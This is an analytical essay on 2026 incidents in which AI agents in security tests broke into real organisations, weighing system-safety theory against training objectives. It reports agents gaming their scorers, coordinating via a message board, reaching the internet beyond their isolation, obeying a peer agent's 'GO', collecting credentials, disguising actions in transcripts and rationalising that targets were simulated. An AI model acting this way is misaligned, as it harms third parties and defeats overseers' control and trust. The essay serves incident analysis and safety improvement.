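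Finally, the help has to arrive in time. With Christiano's tenfold gap and 4% growth, unsafe capital doubles relative to safe capital about every 23 months. If governments took five years to negotiate the agreement that their AI systems proposed, the ratio would rise sixfold, and the owners of unsafe capital would have much more money to spend on opposing the agreement. With a 10% gap, the ratio would rise by only 2%. So the optimistic argument works best if safe AI is already nearly as cheap as unsafe AI and most people can use it. At first, probably only the managers and engineers of the company that built the safe AI could ask it for advice, and its best advice might be to slow down and let a rival overtake them.

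## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Arguments about how AI might cause harm used to rely mostly on imagined cases. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations during security tests. The developers and some outside investigators published detailed accounts, so we can ask where each failure began and whether better theory could have prevented it.

### System safety

Engineers have asked similar questions about crashes and explosions for decades, and their methods make up the discipline of system safety. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline who compared software to early steam boilers, defines system safety as the management of hazards. A hazard is a state that can lead to an accident, such as a boiler having a jammed safety valve.

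In Leveson's theory, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system out of hazardous states. A valve can provide this control, and so can an inspector with the power to shut down a boiler. The controller needs a way to act and an accurate picture of what the system is doing. Leveson lists four ways control can fail: the controller doesn't take an action that safety requires, takes one that creates a hazard, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or stops it too soon.

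An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its legs jolted as they unfolded. Sensors in the legs registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and sensors had worked as designed, but nobody had told the programmers to expect a jolt.

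*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this way of thinking to AI. The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model predicts. The paper describes a model that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The model estimated how ill patients were from how much their treatment cost. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

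The paper draws six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and blame the operator. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, ran a test that showed it would be in trouble if interest rates rose. It responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.

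Kroll and colleagues accept that formal verification can show that a component meets its specification, but say this doesn't establish how components will interact. That is usually true in practice, but a proof can cover interactions. The one about the town's water tank covered the AI, the pump and the tank together. Theorists can prove things about interactions if they know which ones to include, but the engineers of the Mars lander didn't know which ones mattered.

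In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a similar case against the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. The experts mentioned system safety but left it out of their summary and wrote mostly about technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe objects that they confuse safety with reliability. A model that reliably does what people ask can still be dangerous, depending on who is asking and what it is connected to. He concludes that engineers can't achieve safety by working on the model alone, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

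The last claim is too strong, because electricity is about as general-purpose as anything, and most people use it safely every day. But Dobbe could fairly reply that this safety comes from fuses, wiring rules and trained electricians rather than from electricity itself.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

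OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, with no internet access, but they could all download software from a shared server.

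OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe what happened before the attack. In May, during training, agents began leaving each other messages on the server, and some used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a security alert led other staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

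The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI blocked some of the routes they had used and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert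 on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended method. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than steal answers.

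Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that its task didn't permit an attack on Hugging Face and paused. Then a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems to read most of the material, and OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. METR said that no unexplained removal affected its main conclusions.

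### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

A contractor called Irregular provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude was looking for a flag in a fictional company's network and found real systems instead.

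The three Claude models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it came to recognise that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
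- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer who checked 3,000 of these runs at random would have had an 88% chance of finding none of the six. The developer could have correctly concluded that fewer than one in a thousand runs failed and still have missed the break-ins.

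Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures as well. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

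The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported another incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so better configuration alone would not have solved the problem.

### Whether a theorem would have prevented them

The causes of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents belong to several layers:

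| Where the cause lay | OpenAI | Anthropic | Would a theorem have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' pursuit of a score | Agents looked for ways to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve | Models kept looking for the flag, sometimes after signs that the targets were real | Perhaps, but no known theorem applies to trained models |
| Isolation and configuration | A shared server let agents communicate and reach the internet | The test computers had internet access by mistake | Partly at OpenAI; at Anthropic a simple check would have been enough |
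| Staff and contractors | Staff saw warning signs in May and June but the tests continued | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other, and neither noticed for about three months | No |
| Disclosure and law | Hugging Face learned whose agents they were a week after the attack | The affected organisations heard in late July, though the first incident was in April | No |

The quantilizer, which keeps to plans that people might choose, is an example of how a theorem about objectives might help. If skilled people given these tasks would attack an unrelated company once in a million attempts, the quantilizer in the earlier example would do so at most once in ten thousand. Of 20,000 such agents, we would expect at most two to attack, rather than 700. But the one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows how to train a language model to be a quantilizer.

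A simpler calculation shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. Suppose an answer marked correct earns one point and giving up earns nothing. An agent that maximizes points should try any cheat that has a chance of working. If it gets 0.3 points for stopping and reporting a broken task, a cheat is worth trying only if it has more than a 30% chance of success. But the agent will then also give up on a genuine task that it has a 20% chance of solving. Developers can avoid this in training by breaking some tasks on purpose and giving the 0.3 points only for stopping on those. They would still need experiments to find out whether the agent also stops on tasks that nobody knows are broken.

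Proofs would have been most useful for isolation. The seL4 team has proved that its kernel can prevent programs from passing information to each other except through permitted channels. But OpenAI had permitted every agent to use the shared server, and the agents used that access to start their first message board without exploiting any flaw. A proof would have prevented this only if someone had specified that agents must not communicate through the server and had verified the server too. At Anthropic, the actual configuration differed from the intended one, so a proof about the intended configuration would not have applied. Someone could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page.

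Leveson's list fits the decisions at OpenAI well. On 27 June staff didn't give an order that safety required. On 7 July they restarted the tests too soon, and on 19 July they gave the order to stop too late. The list is also theory, and it would have been worth keeping at hand. It helps people look for failures but can't guarantee that they will find them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

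In the early 1980s economists proved a theorem showing that companies will often reveal bad news voluntarily. If customers know that a company has test results, and the company can cheaply publish them in a form that others can check, customers will assume the worst when it says nothing. So all but the worst companies do better by publishing. But the theorem assumes that the company knows its own results, and Anthropic had automatically reviewed only a sample of most of its test transcripts. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic looked for them because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and OpenAI could link its agents to the attack partly because Hugging Face had gone public. Legislators could pass a law requiring companies to look for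 such incidents without waiting for each other.

### Objectives or organisations

The incidents are good evidence for the view that the main problem is what AI systems are trained to pursue. METR found that the agents were preoccupied with their scorer. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour, because agents sometimes got high scores by tampering with their surroundings, and they did so more often as training went on.

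Anthropic tested the idea more directly by training a model on 80 tasks that let models cheat, then putting it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This suggests that rewarding cheating can lead a model to attempt serious harm, though Anthropic doesn't think it is the only cause.

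The evidence for the system safety view is just as good. OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but hadn't applied them to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. OpenAI also says that its current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident.

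Safeguards, like separately written versions of a program, help most when they fail independently. But OpenAI left several off at once because the test was internal. It had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but it could have monitored the agents' reasoning without that problem.

Even the problem with objectives was partly organisational. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. This looks like the effect of permanent rush that Kroll and colleagues describe.

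The incidents fit another of their positions less well. They object to treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and think that worrying about hypothetical inventions distracts from real systems. A few years ago, an attack that hundreds of AI agents organised without anyone ordering it would have counted as hypothetical. The attack arose from interactions between parts of a real system, as they would expect, but it also depended on the agents' ability to find unknown flaws and divide up the work.

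Removing any one of several causes would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so it is more useful to ask which repairs will last than which cause was the real one. Better isolation works only as long as engineers find its flaws before agents do, and these agents found several that nobody knew about. An agent that stops when it reaches the limits of its task would be much safer, but nobody can yet train one reliably. Until someone can, developers need isolation and engineers to look for its flaws.

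### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

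OpenAI and Anthropic are also changing what they reward in training. OpenAI is making more use of scorers that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. Anthropic had already overhauled its training tasks in the spring, and is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss warnings about those tasks.

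Whenever OpenAI trains or tests its more capable models with tools, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning. It is also adding separate layers of isolation, so that breaking through one isn't enough to reach the internet. Anthropic has built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect.

New rules for staff and contractors may matter as much. If OpenAI's staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. But 30 minutes can be a long time. On 11 July, agents obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials and shared them with the other agents within 26 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

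Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution and that the environment is sealed. It also wants them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies when someone has left a connection open, whereas the old sentence was useless once it turned out to be false.

Disclosure and law have changed the least. Both companies published their findings voluntarily, and Anthropic is planning an independent review by METR. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let outside experts investigate the worst, with access to the models and training data. Unlike American air crash investigators, who can demand evidence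 from an airline, METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

### Learning from accidents

Engineers have learned much of what they know about system safety from disasters. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy began a strict programme to keep hulls watertight. The programme has been very successful. The Navy has lost only one submarine at sea since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, after it had shortened the submarine's overhaul by leaving out safety work. If Yudkowsky is right that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, they can't learn how to do it from a failed attempt.

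On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Investigators also need a trustworthy record of what happened. Unlike a boiler, which cannot tamper with its own pressure gauge, an AI agent may be able to falsify that record. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

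System safety engineers would answer that they can look for missing controls before anyone switches a system on, by listing the losses they want to prevent and working out which states could lead to them. They can also learn a great deal from a near miss. The July attack did real damage, but nobody has reported any deaths from it, and it left over a thousand transcripts to study.

Engineers can plan for a hazard only if someone thinks of it, and theorists can help with that. Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines would have reasons to protect themselves and to acquire resources. In July 2026, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the whole group. An engineer who took Omohundro's argument seriously could have put this on a list of hazards 18 years earlier.

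Putting this problem on a list would not have been enough. About ten years before the attack, OpenAI published a well-known example of a program that cheated for points. It was supposed to win a boat race, but it circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished. OpenAI had worked on the problem ever since and had built monitors that could detect such cheating, but it didn't run them on these tests.
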